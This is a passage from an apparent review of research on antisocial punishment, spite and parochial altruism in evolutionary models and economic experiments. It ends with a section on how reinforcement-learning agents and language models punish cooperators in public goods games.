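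Rand and Nowak compared thousands of parameter combinations and found less cooperation where antisocial punishment, the punishment of cooperators, was more common. The line that best fits their results predicts 76% cooperation where strategies that punish cooperators make up 10% of the population, and 33% where they make up 40%. A higher return on contributions usually raised cooperation and lowered antisocial punishment.

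Cooperation creates a reason to punish cooperators. Loners gain from punishing cooperators only because cooperators would otherwise replace them. This is the third kind of coselection described at the beginning, in which one trait creates the conditions for the other. It occurs when non-cooperators can harm cooperators effectively without losing too much themselves. In the combinations where cooperation exceeded 65%, each penalty removed only 0.11 units on average, compared with 7.45 across all combinations. Severe penalties protect whichever strategy is common, so they help cooperators no more than other strategies.

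Experiments give this last point little direct support. Rand and Nowak cite two studies, by Egas and Riedl and by Nikiforakis and Normann, in which people contributed more when punishment was more severe. Rand and Nowak reply that the difference appeared only after several rounds, whereas their model is about habits people bring from daily life, which should show up in the first round. They also suggest that people from countries with a strong rule of law contribute more because public projects there have given them better returns. That may be right, but if the model covers only habits formed outside the laboratory, changing the penalties inside it can hardly test the theory.

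Most of the models also treat each kind of punishment as a separate decision, so we can learn little from them about shared motives. A mutation can make a player punish cooperators without changing how it treats defectors. If the same tendency towards anger caused both kinds of punishment, selection for punishing free riders could also increase the punishment of cooperators, even where punishing cooperators brought no advantage. *Strict or Graduated Punishment* notes that earlier models of antisocial punishment are also limited because they let mutation turn a cooperator into a defector, or a non-punisher into a full punisher, in one step. If traits changed gradually, the outcome might depend on the population's initial traits. A model with gradual changes and a single trait behind both kinds of punishment would better test whether selection for cooperation also makes people more willing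 to harm cooperators.

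## When does selection favour spite, and is it linked to altruism?

Harming others can spread even when it also harms those who do it, as with the loners in Rand and Nowak's model. The general condition for when this happens comes from the theory of altruism.

### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when selection favours an act that changes how many offspring others have. His rule, in the form that Patel and colleagues use, is

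−C + RB > 0

where C is what the actor loses, B is what the other individual gains, and R is the relatedness between them. For full siblings R is 0.5, so selection favours giving up one offspring if a sibling then has more than two extra.

When the act is harmful, B is negative. If the actor also loses by it, the left side can be positive only if R is negative too. This is possible because relatedness is a comparison:

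R = (Q − Q̄) / (1 − Q̄)

Here Q is the probability that the actor and the target share a gene, and Q̄ is its average over some reference population. R is negative when the target is less genetically similar to the actor than average. When such a target loses offspring, the places those offspring would have filled go to individuals more likely to carry the actor's genes.

Hamilton at first thought selection could never favour spite. He changed his mind after discussions with George Price, another evolutionary theorist, and in 1970 published an argument that it could.

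### Harm among a few competitors

Relatedness to everyone else is automatically negative if the reference population includes the actor. Suppose there are N individuals and the actor harms others at random. It shares a gene with itself with probability 1 and with each of the others with probability Q, so the average is

Q̄ = 1/N + Q(N − 1)/N

Putting this into the formula for relatedness gives R = −1/(N − 1). An act that costs the actor c and takes h from the others therefore spreads if

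h/(N − 1) > c

With five competitors, R is −1/4 and the harm must be more than 4 times the cost. With 100 competitors, R is −1/99 and the harm must be more than 99 times the cost.

The same condition follows without genetics. The actor's payoff falls by c while the average payoff of the others falls by h/(N − 1), so the actor gains on its average rival only if h/(N − 1) is greater than c. In the four-player laboratory game, the punisher loses 1 and the target loses 3, which lowers the average of the three others by 3/3 = 1. Free riders therefore gained nothing on the average of the others by punishing a cooperator. The same comparison would apply to AI agents if developers chose which ones to keep by rank.

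Suppose every animal in a population has ten young, but there is room for an average of only one per parent to survive. One animal gives up one of its own young to destroy six of a rival's.

| Young that survive, on average | Population of 5 | Population of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Every animal, without the harm | 1 | 1 |
| Actor | 1.05 | 0.91 |
| Target | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Each of the others | 1.16 | 1.01 |

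In the small population, 43 young, nine of them the actor's, compete for five places. In the large one, the actor would have to destroy more than 99 young to benefit, which means the entire broods of ten rivals. Bystanders do better than the actor in both populations because they face less competition and gave nothing up.

### Is this harm spiteful or selfish?

The actor in the population of five ends up with more surviving young than it otherwise would, so the harm is selfish, as in the earlier example of the wrecked nests. Several earlier papers, including Hamilton's, had called such harm spite. Patel and colleagues argue that these papers misclassified it because they counted the young the actor gives up as its cost but left its gain from weaker competition in the relatedness term.

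To keep the two apart, Patel and colleagues divide the population into the actor, the individuals it harms, and the unharmed individuals who benefit from weaker competition. If the population stays the same size, the effects on surviving offspring must cancel out:

−C + B₁ + B₂ = 0

where B₁ is the effect on the harmed and B₂ the effect on the unharmed. If the actor shares a gene with the harmed with probability Q₁ and with the unharmed with probability Q₂, selection favours the act when −C + Q₁B₁ + Q₂B₂ is positive. Replacing B₂ with C − B₁ turns this into Hamilton's rule again:

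−C + B₁(Q₁ − Q₂)/(1 − Q₂) > 0

If the harm is random, Q₁ equals Q₂ and the second term disappears. The act can then spread only if the actor gains, which makes it selfish. True spite therefore needs some form of kin discrimination, so that the harm falls on less similar individuals.

For example, suppose an insect larva shares a gene with its sister with probability 0.5 and with a stranger with probability 0, and it attacks the stranger. On average, the attacker loses 0.2 surviving offspring, the stranger loses 0.5, and the sister gains the 0.7 that they lose. The attacker's relatedness to the stranger is (0 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = −1. Selection favours the attack, although it leaves the attacker worse off, because −0.2 + (−1)(−0.5) = 0.3, which is positive.

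Both ways of counting predict the same behaviour. The general version of the rule in *How to distinguish altruism from spite* (2013) adds up an act's lifetime effects on everyone, including the actor, with each effect weighted by relatedness. Selection favours the act if the sum is positive, whatever the act is called. But the distinction does matter for whether spite and altruism are linked. Spite requires relatives who benefit, while selfish harm requires only that competitors are few, so selfish harm could evolve in a species with no altruism.

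Patel and colleagues applied their method to "super-territories", which some biologists had explained as a spiteful way of keeping others from breeding. In their model, the best size for a territory is 1/(aN), where a is the loss of fertility for each extra unit of territory and N is the number of competitors, so with ten times as many competitors the best territory is a tenth as large. Owners of large territories gain because their own offspring face less competition, so the behaviour is selfish. The best size is the same whether the young disperse or stay near home, because two effects of staying cancel exactly. Neighbours are more closely related, which makes harming them less worthwhile, but competition is also more local, which makes harming them more worthwhile.

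### One act that helps and harms

Lehmann, Bargum and Reuter (2006) showed in *An evolutionary analysis of the relationship between spite and altruism* that any spiteful trait is also altruistic in a population of constant size. If the actor and the target both lose, other individuals must gain as much as the two lose together. In the example above, the larva's attack is spiteful towards the stranger and altruistic towards the sister.

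The same arithmetic works in the other direction. If the larva gave up 0.2 offspring to feed its sister and she gained 0.7, other individuals would lose 0.5, because the number of places is fixed. That loss would come from competition rather than an attack, but it would be just as large.

Here one trait has two effects, so the link is closer than in coselection, which involves two traits. But the link is narrow, and doesn't mean that an animal that shares food will also attack strangers. And if helping lets the whole population grow, it doesn't have to harm anyone.

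Direct help and direct harm also do best under different conditions. In *Spite and the scale of competition*, Gardner and West point out that local competition weakens selection for altruism between relatives but strengthens selection for spite. If a few neighbours compete for the same places, the extra young that an animal helps a relative to raise may displace the young of other relatives. Harming an unrelated neighbour opens up places that relatives can fill. If the young spread over a wide area, strangers take most of those places, so the widespread competition that favours helping relatives weakens selection for spite.

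### Bacteria that share iron and poison rivals

The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* both helps and harms its neighbours. It releases pyoverdine, a molecule that captures scarce iron, which nearby cells can also use. It also releases the pyocin toxins mentioned earlier. Cells with the gene for a toxin also carry a linked gene for immunity to it, so the toxin spares relatives without the bacteria having to recognise them.

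In *Spite versus Cheats*, Inglis, Brown and Buckling asked whether cooperation changes how strongly selection favours spite. They mixed a strain that makes both pyoverdine and the toxin with a rival strain that the toxin could kill. Some rivals made pyoverdine too, while others were mutants that made much less and used what their neighbours produced. The toxin producers made up between 0.1% and 99.9% of the starting mixture, and the researchers counted the survivors after 96 hours. They repeated the experiment with a version of the first strain that could not make the toxin.

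Against rivals that also made pyoverdine, the toxin was most useful when its producers were at intermediate frequencies. When producers are rare, other cells take most of the resources freed by the killing, and when they are common, few rivals are left to kill. Against the cheating mutants, producers did best at higher frequencies.

A possible reason, based on the researchers' mathematical model, is that cells that share iron grow fast where they are common, so making a fixed amount of toxin slows their growth by a smaller proportion. In the model, cooperating strengthened selection for spite where conditions already favoured cooperation, and weakened it elsewhere. Cooperation can therefore make spite more advantageous, even though spite alone does best under local competition and cooperation alone does best under wider competition.

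The experimental evidence is less clear-cut than the model because the competing strains also differed in other ways. Even the version without the toxin did slightly worse against cooperators the more common it was, which the model did not predict. The toxin also kills any cell without immunity, whether or not that cell shares iron, so although these bacteria both cooperate and kill, they don't punish cheats.

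### Altruism within groups and hostility between them

People may similarly combine help and harm by making sacrifices for their own group and fighting other groups. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Choi and Bowles (2007) used a simulation to study whether the two behaviours could have evolved together.

Each agent in the simulation inherits two separate traits. It is either altruistic or not, and altruists make a personal sacrifice to contribute to a public good for their group. It is also either tolerant or parochial. Tolerant agents benefit from peaceful dealings with other groups, while parochial agents are hostile and give up those benefits. Only agents that are both altruistic and parochial fight, because fighting requires both hostility to other groups and willingness to die for one's own.

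The model has 20 groups of 26 agents, and a quarter of each generation moves to a random group. Each group meets another once per generation. If t₁ and t₂ are the shares of tolerant agents in the two groups, the meeting is hostile with probability 1 − t₁t₂. Two groups that are each 90% tolerant have a 19% chance of a hostile meeting.

Evenly matched groups avoid fighting, so the probability that a hostile meeting leads to war equals the difference between the proportion of fighters in each group. War kills 14% of the fighters on both sides. If the side with more fighters wins, the losing group also loses a fraction of its remaining members equal to 2.5 times that difference, and the winners' offspring take their places. For example, if 60% of one group and 40% of the other are fighters, one hostile meeting in five leads to war, and defeat kills half of the losing group's remaining members.

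In Choi and Bowles's model, tolerant agents who don't contribute do best within any one group, and neither altruism nor parochialism can spread alone. Yet the population spent most of its time with either mostly parochial altruists or mostly tolerant non-altruists, and occasionally switched abruptly between these states. Parochial agents bring about the wars in which having altruists benefits a group, and without altruists to fight, hostility would gain nothing. The two traits mix freely in every generation, so the link comes from this mutual dependence rather than from how agents inherit them.

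The fighting also counts as evolutionary spite, because it harms the enemy and leaves fighters with fewer offspring than they would have as another type, even after counting their share in a victory. The rest of the fighter's group benefits, as Lehmann and colleagues' account requires.

The simulation doesn't depend on an implausible amount of war. When parochial altruists were common, 3.6% of the population died in war each generation, and Choi and Bowles cite an estimate for real foragers that is more than three times as high. But parochial altruists became less common when groups were larger or migration was more frequent.

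*Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues, 2025) reports that critics attacked the assumptions that tied the model to prehistoric life, and that most scholars now find the genetic version implausible. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* mentions two competing explanations of human cooperation, shared childcare and the demands of foraging. Conflict may also change people's preferences within a lifetime or over a few generations, and Böhm and colleagues tested this version in five studies with 1,121 people.

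Researchers measured how generous people were to a member of their own group and, separately, how they divided money between a member of their own group and an outsider. In the German and American samples, more generous people also treated the two groups more equally, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.62. Among 111 members of the Nyangatom, a small society in Ethiopia in frequent armed conflict with its neighbours, generosity and equal treatment were uncorrelated. Generous people were therefore not more parochial in any of the samples.

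The simulation predicts that conflict makes people both more altruistic and more parochial. Nyangatom living near hostile groups were more generous to their own group than those living further away, but no more parochial. In a study of 236 Americans, people were more parochial towards the group they saw as most in conflict with their own than towards the group they saw as least in conflict, but they were no more generous to their own group. Each study supports only half of the prediction, and neither could randomly assign people to conflict.

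Generous people may still harm outsiders if this is the only way to help their group. Böhm and colleagues let 193 fans of two rival German football clubs keep money or spend it to help their own side at the other's expense. More generous fans spent more, as did more parochial ones. The researchers then gave 425 American Democrats and Republicans a third option, helping their own side without harming the other. Generosity predicted this harmless help much more strongly than it predicted harmful help.

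Mifune (2022), in *Null results for the steal-framing effect on out-group aggression*, notes that participants in experiments that let them harm outsiders have repeatedly shown no aggression towards them. He suspected that participants hadn't realised how an attack would benefit their own group, but stressing this to 176 Japanese students in two experiments did not make them more aggressive. These games involve small sums of money, so they cannot show what people would do when land or survival is at stake. But they suggest that altruism towards one's own group doesn't by itself make people want to harm outsiders.

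### How spite can produce fair division

In a 2014 model of the ultimatum game, the philosophers Patrick Forber and Rory Smead showed that spite can also support fair behaviour. Players either offer half or make a low offer, and either accept anything or reject low offers. *Strategy intervention for the evolution of fairness* (Zhang and Fu, 2017) describes the four resulting strategies and the payoffs. The table uses 10 tokens and a low offer of 1, and each pair plays twice so that both players make an offer.

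| Strategy | Against selfish | Against fair | Against altruistic | Against spiteful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish (offers 1, accepts anything) | 10 | 5 | 14 | 1 |
| Fair (offers 5, rejects 1) | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Altruistic (offers 5, accepts anything) | 6 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Spiteful (offers 1, rejects 1) | 9 | 5 | 14 | 0 |

A spiteful player who meets a selfish one turns down a token, but leaves the selfish player with only 1 token in total. A fair player earns 5 tokens against a spiteful one, because the spiteful player accepts the fair offer. Offering half therefore earns more than offering little when spite is common.

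Altruistic players have the opposite effect, because selfish players exploit them. If selfish, fair and altruistic players are equally common, the selfish earn 9.7 on average and the fair 8.3. If spiteful players are added and all four types are equally common, the selfish and the fair both earn 7.5. Zhang and Fu also found that altruists gave selfishness an advantage over fairness, and that spiteful players removed it, in finite populations where payoffs affect reproduction only slightly. Fairness gained an advantage only when they added more strategies, including fair players who reject offers that are too generous as well as too low.

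Spiteful players earn nothing when they meet one another, so this route to fairness needs something that keeps them in the population. In Forber and Smead's model, players meet their own type less often than they would by chance, so spiteful players mostly face opponents they can profit from.

People who reject low offers seem to be a similar mixture. *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game* (Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues, 2014) reports two large experiments in which people also played a game where one person alone decides how to divide the money. Some of those who had rejected low offers divided it fairly, while others were spiteful. Both groups make low offers risky, even though the spiteful group doesn't want a fair division.

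Two later models use different conditions from Forber and Smead's. In *Prejudice driven spite*, Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty (2025) added prejudiced players, who offer more to each other and demand less from each other, but do the opposite with everyone else. Suppose that a low offer is 0.1 of the total, a high demand is 0.5, and prejudice shifts each by e. Two prejudiced spiteful players can then make a deal if 0.1 + e is at least 0.5 − e, that is, if e is at least 0.2.

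In populations of 100 with strong selection, spiteful strategies were rare below this threshold and jumped to about half of the population above it. There was no jump when prejudiced players were hostile to others but did not favour their own type. So in this model too, favouring insiders helps hostility to outsiders spread.

Almost everyone is prejudiced above the threshold, so most meetings between "spiteful" players end in a deal. If e is 0.25, they offer each other 0.35 and demand at least 0.25, so the offers are low but accepted, and no payoff is destroyed. The model also does little to explain fairness, because it shows how spiteful strategies become common, not how equal offers do.

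In *Stochastic ultimatum game*, Patra, Mandal and Chakraborty (2026) model how spite and fairness can alternate as a natural resource shrinks and recovers. An owner repeatedly offers another player a share of the harvest in return for help. If they agree, they harvest and the resource shrinks. Otherwise, both get nothing and it can recover. When the resource grows slowly and is depleted, selection favours spite, in the form of low offers and high demands. The players then fail to agree, so the resource recovers. Once it is plentiful, selection favours equal division, because the players meet again and the helper gains from a reputation for refusing low offers. The harvests then deplete the resource, and the cycle repeats. When the resource grows quickly, it recovers despite the harvests, so fairness is common and spite is rare.

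Patra, Mandal and Chakraborty call the failed deals spiteful because both players lose in that round. But the players can gain over the whole interaction. A full harvest every second round is worth more than a poor one every round if a depleted resource yields less than half of a full harvest and the players care about the future. The refusals then resemble investment more than evolutionary spite, for the same reason that Patel and colleagues regard large territories as selfish.

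### When agents choose whom to meet

The meetings that favour spite can also arise on their own. Fulker, Forber and colleagues simulated 50 agents who learned both how to behave and whom to visit (*Spite is contagious in dynamic networks*, 2021). Two social agents earn 1 each when they meet. A spiteful agent gives up c to reduce its partner's payoff by b, where b and c add up to 1. If b is 0.8 and c is 0.2, a spiteful agent who meets a social one earns 0.8 and the social agent earns 0.2, while two spiteful agents earn nothing.

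Every agent visits one other agent per round and gradually learns to visit those it earns most with. Occasionally it copies the behaviour of an agent that earns more per meeting. Since everyone learns to visit social agents, spiteful agents get few visitors and mostly meet social partners, earning 0.8 each time. Social agents get visits from both types, and if a third of a social agent's meetings are with spiteful agents, it earns only 0.73 on average. Others then copy the spiteful agents, and spite can take over the population, after which everyone earns nothing.

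In the usual theory, spite can spread only if agents meet the other type more often than chance by a margin of at least c/b, where c is the cost of a spiteful act and b is the harm it does. With these numbers, the margin is a quarter. In the simulation, spite spread without any such overall pattern, because social agents mostly met each other while spiteful agents mostly met social ones. A simplified version of the model gives the condition 3b − c > 2, so b must be above 0.75 here. A single spiteful agent can then start the takeover if the harm is more than three times the cost.

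This result depends on what agents copy. When Fulker and colleagues let agents copy whoever had earned the most in total, spite quickly died out, because social agents take part in many more meetings. When they made strategies spread as they would through biological reproduction, spite still took over in many runs, but less reliably.

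## Can cooperation last without revenge and spite?

When students could punish one another, contributions were high in Boston but low in Athens, where people often punished cooperators. A better arrangement than anonymous punishment would sustain cooperation in both places with little antisocial punishment or revenge. Researchers have tried revealing who punished, replacing penalties with rewards, letting people leave bad partners, and giving the power to punish to an institution.

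### Making punishers known

In Rand and Nowak's model, where anyone could be punished, players never knew in advance how others would punish. Hilbe and Traulsen changed this in their 2012 model. In each meeting, a coin toss makes one player the donor and the other the recipient. The donor can give up c to give the recipient b, and the recipient can then give up γ to make the donor lose β. Some recipients punish only donors who refused to help, some punish only donors who helped, some punish every donor, and some punish none.

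The donor knows the recipient's type with probability λ. Some donors ignore this information. Others are opportunists, who use it to help recipients who punish only refusals and to refuse everyone else. When opportunists don't know the recipient's type, some help and some refuse.

Suppose that all donors are opportunists who refuse when they know nothing, and that nobody punishes. Nobody helps, so everyone earns 0. If one recipient starts to punish refusals, informed donors help and the recipient gains b. Uninformed donors still refuse, and the recipient pays γ to punish them. In a large population, punishing refusals is worthwhile if

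λb > (1 − λ)γ, that is, if λ > γ/(b + γ)

With b = 4 and γ = 1, donors must know the recipient's habits in more than a fifth of meetings.

The other kinds of punishment bring no such benefit. Opportunists won't help someone known to punish helpers. They also won't help someone known to punish everyone, because helping wouldn't prevent the penalty. Antisocial punishers therefore receive less help when their reputation is known, and they give up some of their own payoff to punish donors who help without knowing it. In one calculation with 80 players and strong selection, the population cooperated about 90% of the time once λ was just above the threshold, and recipients punished only refusals. When donors knew nothing about recipients' reputations, they refused to help. Antisocial punishers then had no helpers to punish, so their strategy didn't lower their payoff, and they became common by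 chance.

Recipients who punish everyone can spread only if β > γ(n − 1), where n is the population size. The previous section gave the same condition for harm among a few competitors. Hilbe and Traulsen note that many experiments combine anonymity, small groups and punishment that costs the punisher little, all of which favour such harm, so experiments may exaggerate how spiteful people are elsewhere.

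The model covers revenge less fully. Hilbe and Traulsen represent it by making punishment reduce the punisher's payoff as much as the target's, as if every target struck back. This raises the threshold from about 20% to about 40%, and cooperation still spreads above it. But because revenge is a fixed loss in this version rather than a habit that could die out, the model doesn't test whether reputation would reduce it.

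Reputations must also be fairly accurate. When donors had information in 30% of meetings, cooperation survived if one reputation in ten was wrong, but not if errors were much more common. Larger groups need more information too. In a public goods game with m players, where a contribution of c produces rc for the group, the threshold in a large population is

λ > mγ/(rc + mγ)

where λ is now the probability of knowing how all the other members punish. With r = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.5, the threshold is 45% in a group of five and 77% in a group of 20. It is also harder to know the habits of 19 people than of four, so this arrangement suits small groups best.

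Punishers might also gain if people preferred them as partners. In *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*, Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani (2022) found that people do not punish more on behalf of others when they are competing for a partner. This doesn't contradict Hilbe and Traulsen, whose punishers gain by deterring donors from defecting rather than by attracting partners. But it removes one reason to expect people to build a reputation for responsible punishment.

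### Rewarding contributors

In *Positive Interactions Promote Public Cooperation*, Rand, Dreber and colleagues (2009) tested whether rewards could replace punishment. They had 192 students from the Boston area play 50 rounds of the public goods game in groups of four, with the usual 20 tokens and returns. The groups never changed, each player kept the same identifying number, and nobody knew when the game would end. After each round, players in some groups could pay 4 tokens to take 12 from another member. In other groups they could pay 4 to give another member 12, and in a third set of groups they could do either.

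| Option after each round | Number of groups | Groups that reached full contribution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 4 |
| Punish | 10 | 8 |
| Reward | 11 | 8 |
| Punish or reward | 11 | 9 |

Rewards sustained contributions as well as punishment did, and groups that could reward earned more. The lowest-earning reward-only group earned more than the highest-earning punishment-only group. Much of this advantage comes from the rules of the game, since every reward creates 8 tokens regardless of its effect on the public good. If everyone contributes fully and rewards everyone else, each player earns 32 + 3 × 8 = 56 tokens a round, while players who can only punish can average at most 32. When earnings were measured as a share of the maximum possible, rewards and punishment did not differ significantly.

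When players could both reward and punish each other, groups that more often rewarded people for contributing at least the average contributed more, but groups that more often punished low contributors did not. There were only ten groups, but the relationship with rewards remained when Rand and colleagues controlled for first-round contributions, so it doesn't seem to arise just because some groups started out more cooperative.

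Rewards may also set a higher standard than punishment does. In the reward-only groups, only players who contributed 16 to 20 tokens were more likely than not to receive a reward from another member. Punishment depended on how a player's contribution compared with the group's average. If everyone in a group gives 8 tokens, nobody stands out as a target for punishment, but members are unlikely to get many rewards.

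The experiment also partly tests whether making punishers known prevents antisocial punishment. Players could see who had punished them, yet in the punishment-only groups they punished above-average contributors more often than average ones. This may have been revenge, which is easier when people know who punished them.

Players who can't punish one another can still act on a grudge by withholding a reward. This saves them 4 tokens and leaves the other person 12 tokens worse off than giving the reward would. Rand and colleagues regard this as a form of punishment, but suggest that it is less aggressive and may do less damage to a relationship.

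Rewards seem to work only when people can recognise one another and meet again. Rand and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which rewards were largely ineffective and players had limited opportunities to return favours. One of these experiments changed players' identifying numbers every round. Rand and colleagues' own participants came from a city where antisocial punishment is rare, so it is uncertain whether rewards would work as well in Athens or Muscat.

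### When defectors reward one another

In the reward-only group where contributions collapsed, three of the six pairs still rewarded each other regularly. People can therefore keep exchanging private favours while a common project fails. Researchers use models of *antisocial rewarding*, in which players reward defectors, to examine whether such rewards could stop cooperation from evolving.

*Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding* (Pal and Hilbe, 2022) uses the same game between donors and recipients, but lets the recipient pay γ to reward the donor instead of punishing. If all donors are opportunists who help when they know nothing about the recipient, a recipient who rewards helpers earns b − γ. A recipient who rewards nobody receives help only from uninformed donors, so earns (1 − λ)b on average. Rewarding helpers is therefore better if λ > γ/b,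 which means λ must exceed a quarter when b = 4 and γ = 1.

A recipient who rewards defectors loses γ with each reward and gives informed donors no reason to help. In Pal and Hilbe's simulations with costly rewards, rewarding defectors became common only when players knew very little about one another and met their own type fairly often, so that defectors who gave rewards also received them. Rewarding defectors can also be stable if the rewarder benefits too, but in that case it was rare unless reputations were hard to learn.

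Szolnoki and Perc (2015), in *Antisocial pool rewarding does not deter public cooperation*, studied a model without reputation, in which players on a lattice belong to overlapping groups of five. Cooperators pay 1 unit into the public project. Some pay another unit into a reward fund, which grows and pays out only to its contributors. Some defectors run an identical fund for themselves. A contributor to either fund makes a profit if at least one other group member pays into the same fund.

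Although the two funds are identical, they help cooperators on the lattice. Cooperators there survive without the funds only if contributions to the project are multiplied by more than 3.74, but the funds let them survive at lower values. At 3.5, raising the return on both funds can change a population entirely of rewarding defectors into one entirely of rewarding cooperators. When players mix freely instead and the two rewarding types start out equally common, rewarding defectors take over if contributions are multiplied by less than the group size.

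The funds encourage players to gather with their own type, which benefits cooperators more. A cluster of either type profits from its fund, but only a cluster of cooperators also profits from the public project. This advantage depends on limiting each fund to the players who contribute to it. Szolnoki and Perc cite another model in which players who gave no rewards could benefit from those who did, and antisocial rewarding could make cooperation collapse.

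Perc, Jordan and colleagues (2017) review lattice models in *Statistical physics of human cooperation* and conclude that antisocial punishment can undermine the enforcement of cooperation, but they find no such damage from antisocial rewarding. A likely reason is that fines reduce the payoffs of nearby cooperators, while rewards to defectors do not.

### Leaving a bad partner

People who can leave a bad partner have less need to punish. *Partner choice versus punishment in human Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2016) compares leaving and punishing in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with and without the option to change partners. The experiment tests the prediction that people punish more when they can't leave.

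Two other studies support this prediction. Arai (2022) compared 519 people in the United States with 520 in Japan, where people have fewer opportunities to form new relationships. In both countries, people who thought that others could easily find new partners returned more favours and punished less. The study also varied a cue that participants could switch partners. Participants noticed the cue, but their behaviour depended on how easily they thought people could change partners in real life. The main result is therefore a correlation, and something else about their lives may explain it.

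*Motivational systems in dyadic cooperation are designed for reputation-based partner choice* includes an experiment that varied anonymity and group membership to signal whether others were judging participants as possible partners. Participants who had reason to think they were being judged were keener to cooperate and less keen to punish. But anonymity and group membership can also affect behaviour in other ways.

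Letting people choose their partners may not protect the most generous people. In Pleasant and Barclay's experiment, described earlier, antisocial punishment was more common when participants were about to compete for partners. Partner choice may therefore reduce punishment overall but, if people can still punish, give them a reason to attack generous rivals.

People also need to be able to refuse partners. In the simulations by Fulker and colleagues, spite spread because social agents could choose whom to visit but could not turn away spiteful visitors. Leaving isn't practical when everyone depends on the same resource, such as a fishery.

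Groups can sometimes exclude free riders instead of taking revenge on them. *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2013) models cooperators who can prevent free riders from sharing the benefits. In the model, exclusion can sustain cooperation even when it lowers the excluder's own payoff and sometimes fails, and it doesn't require reputations or repeated meetings.

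The four-player game shows why exclusion can work. When three players contribute fully and one free rides, the project pays each player 24 tokens. If the contributors exclude the free rider, they get 32 each. Excluding the free rider is therefore immediately worthwhile for a contributor if it costs them less than 8 tokens, whereas costly punishment brings no such immediate gain.

But the same arithmetic applies to excluding a contributor. Once the contributions are in the project, excluding any one player gives each of the others 8 more. In a one-round game, a free rider who could exclude people would gain by excluding a cooperator. This is less attractive when players meet repeatedly, since the excluded person is unlikely to contribute again. Exclusion therefore needs a rule about who may exclude whom, as well as a benefit that the group can withhold, such as a shared harvest rather than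 clean air.

### Handing punishment to an institution

In 2006, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach ran an experiment with seven populations of 12 people. Over 30 rounds, each person could repeatedly choose between a group whose members could punish and reward one another and a group where they could not. Most people avoided the group with sanctions at first, but eventually everyone moved to it and contributed heavily. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* reports that the result replicated with 1,008 people in seven laboratories. Researchers have since used the design with language models.

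Gürerk and colleagues call the group with sanctions an institution, but its members still did the punishing themselves. The experiment shows that people may come to prefer a group with punishment when they can compare it with one without. It is weaker evidence that such groups avoid the harmful traits, because members could still punish cooperators. Members could also leave, and the group might not work as well if they couldn't.

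*Pool punishment* is more centralised, with players paying in advance into a fund that fines free riders. In *The probabilistic pool punishment proportional to the difference of payoff*, Ohdaira (2022) cites an experiment by Traulsen and colleagues in which most participants would choose this system if it also punished second-order free riders, who contribute to the project but not to the fund. Without such a rule, second-order free riders save the cost of paying into the fund, even when there is nobody to fine. In Ohdaira's simulation of 1,000 players with four neighbours each, second-order free riders replaced nearly all the players who paid into an ordinary fund.

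To reduce the cost, Ohdaira lets a player pay into the fund only when that player earns less than their neighbours' average. The probability of paying is the shortfall divided by the player's own earnings, so a player who earns 2 units when the neighbours average 2.5 pays with probability 0.25. Many more of the fund's supporters survived under this rule. Paying because one is behind resembles rivalry, but it does not harm cooperators in the model because the fund can fine only defectors. The rule could be dangerous if players also decided whom to fine.

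Whether shared punishment reduces revenge is less clear, because Ohdaira's model doesn't include revenge. Paying in advance should make punishment less personal, since contributors don't yet know who will be fined. An impartial authority, perhaps one elected by the group, might also provoke less anger than a rival player, because Muñoz-Herrera and Nikiforakis found that people retaliate when they suspect bad motives. But hiding who paid is probably not enough, since people in the 16-city experiment seem to have taken revenge without knowing who had punished them.

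An authority also needs more than the power to punish. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, paired strong players with weak ones in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Defectors were most likely to switch to cooperating when their partner had cooperated, and punishing them as well did not make them more likely to switch. The strong players played the game themselves, so the experiment doesn't test an impartial authority.

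Defectors can also use central punishment against cooperators. In Salahshour's model, described earlier, defectors who funded such punishment took over when punishment was effective but the public good gave a low return.

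## What do artificial agents do when they can punish?

In the models described so far, researchers specified the possible strategies in advance, and selection determined which ones spread. Artificial agents can also learn to punish. Some start with no strategy and learn by trial and error. Others are language models, trained on vast amounts of human writing before they play a game. Both kinds have punished cooperators in experiments, though often because of how the experiment was set up.

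### How a learning agent comes to punish

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually comes to prefer the actions that bring more. A common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in situation s. After each step the agent corrects its estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

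Here r is the reward the agent has just received, and max Q(s′, a′) is its estimate of the value of the best action in the next situation. α sets how fast the agent learns, and γ sets how much weight it gives to later rewards.

To allow punishment, the designer adds a "punish" action that reduces the rewards of both the punisher and the target. Suppose punishing reduces an agent's own reward by 3 units and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The agent will learn to punish only if doing so raises the value of its expected rewards from the next step onward by more than 3/0.9, or about 3.3 units. This is hard to discover by trial and error because the benefit appears only after the target, which is also still learning, changes its behavior.

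Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, avoided this difficulty by making punishment automatic. Their 10,000 agents learned only whether to cooperate with their neighbours in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, every cooperator had a 20% chance of having to fine all its defecting neighbours. Agents could not punish cooperators, so antisocial punishment could not appear.

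Even so, punishment sometimes reduced cooperation. About 47% of agents cooperated when there were no fines. When each fine cost the punisher 0.4 units, cooperation almost vanished unless the fine took at least 0.63 units from the defector. Cooperators risked having to pay for fines, so the agents learned to defect.

### Agents that could punish cooperators

An early and simple approach was to give agents a punishing action and let them find a use for it. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, place a 2018 study by Hughes and colleagues in this category. Hughes and colleagues made agents averse to inequity, so that unequal rewards counted as a loss, and found that this improved cooperation. Such a design does not protect cooperators, and an agent that dislikes being behind has a reason to punish whoever is ahead. In a public goods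 game, the player ahead is usually a free rider, so envious agents would mostly punish players whom others want to punish anyway.

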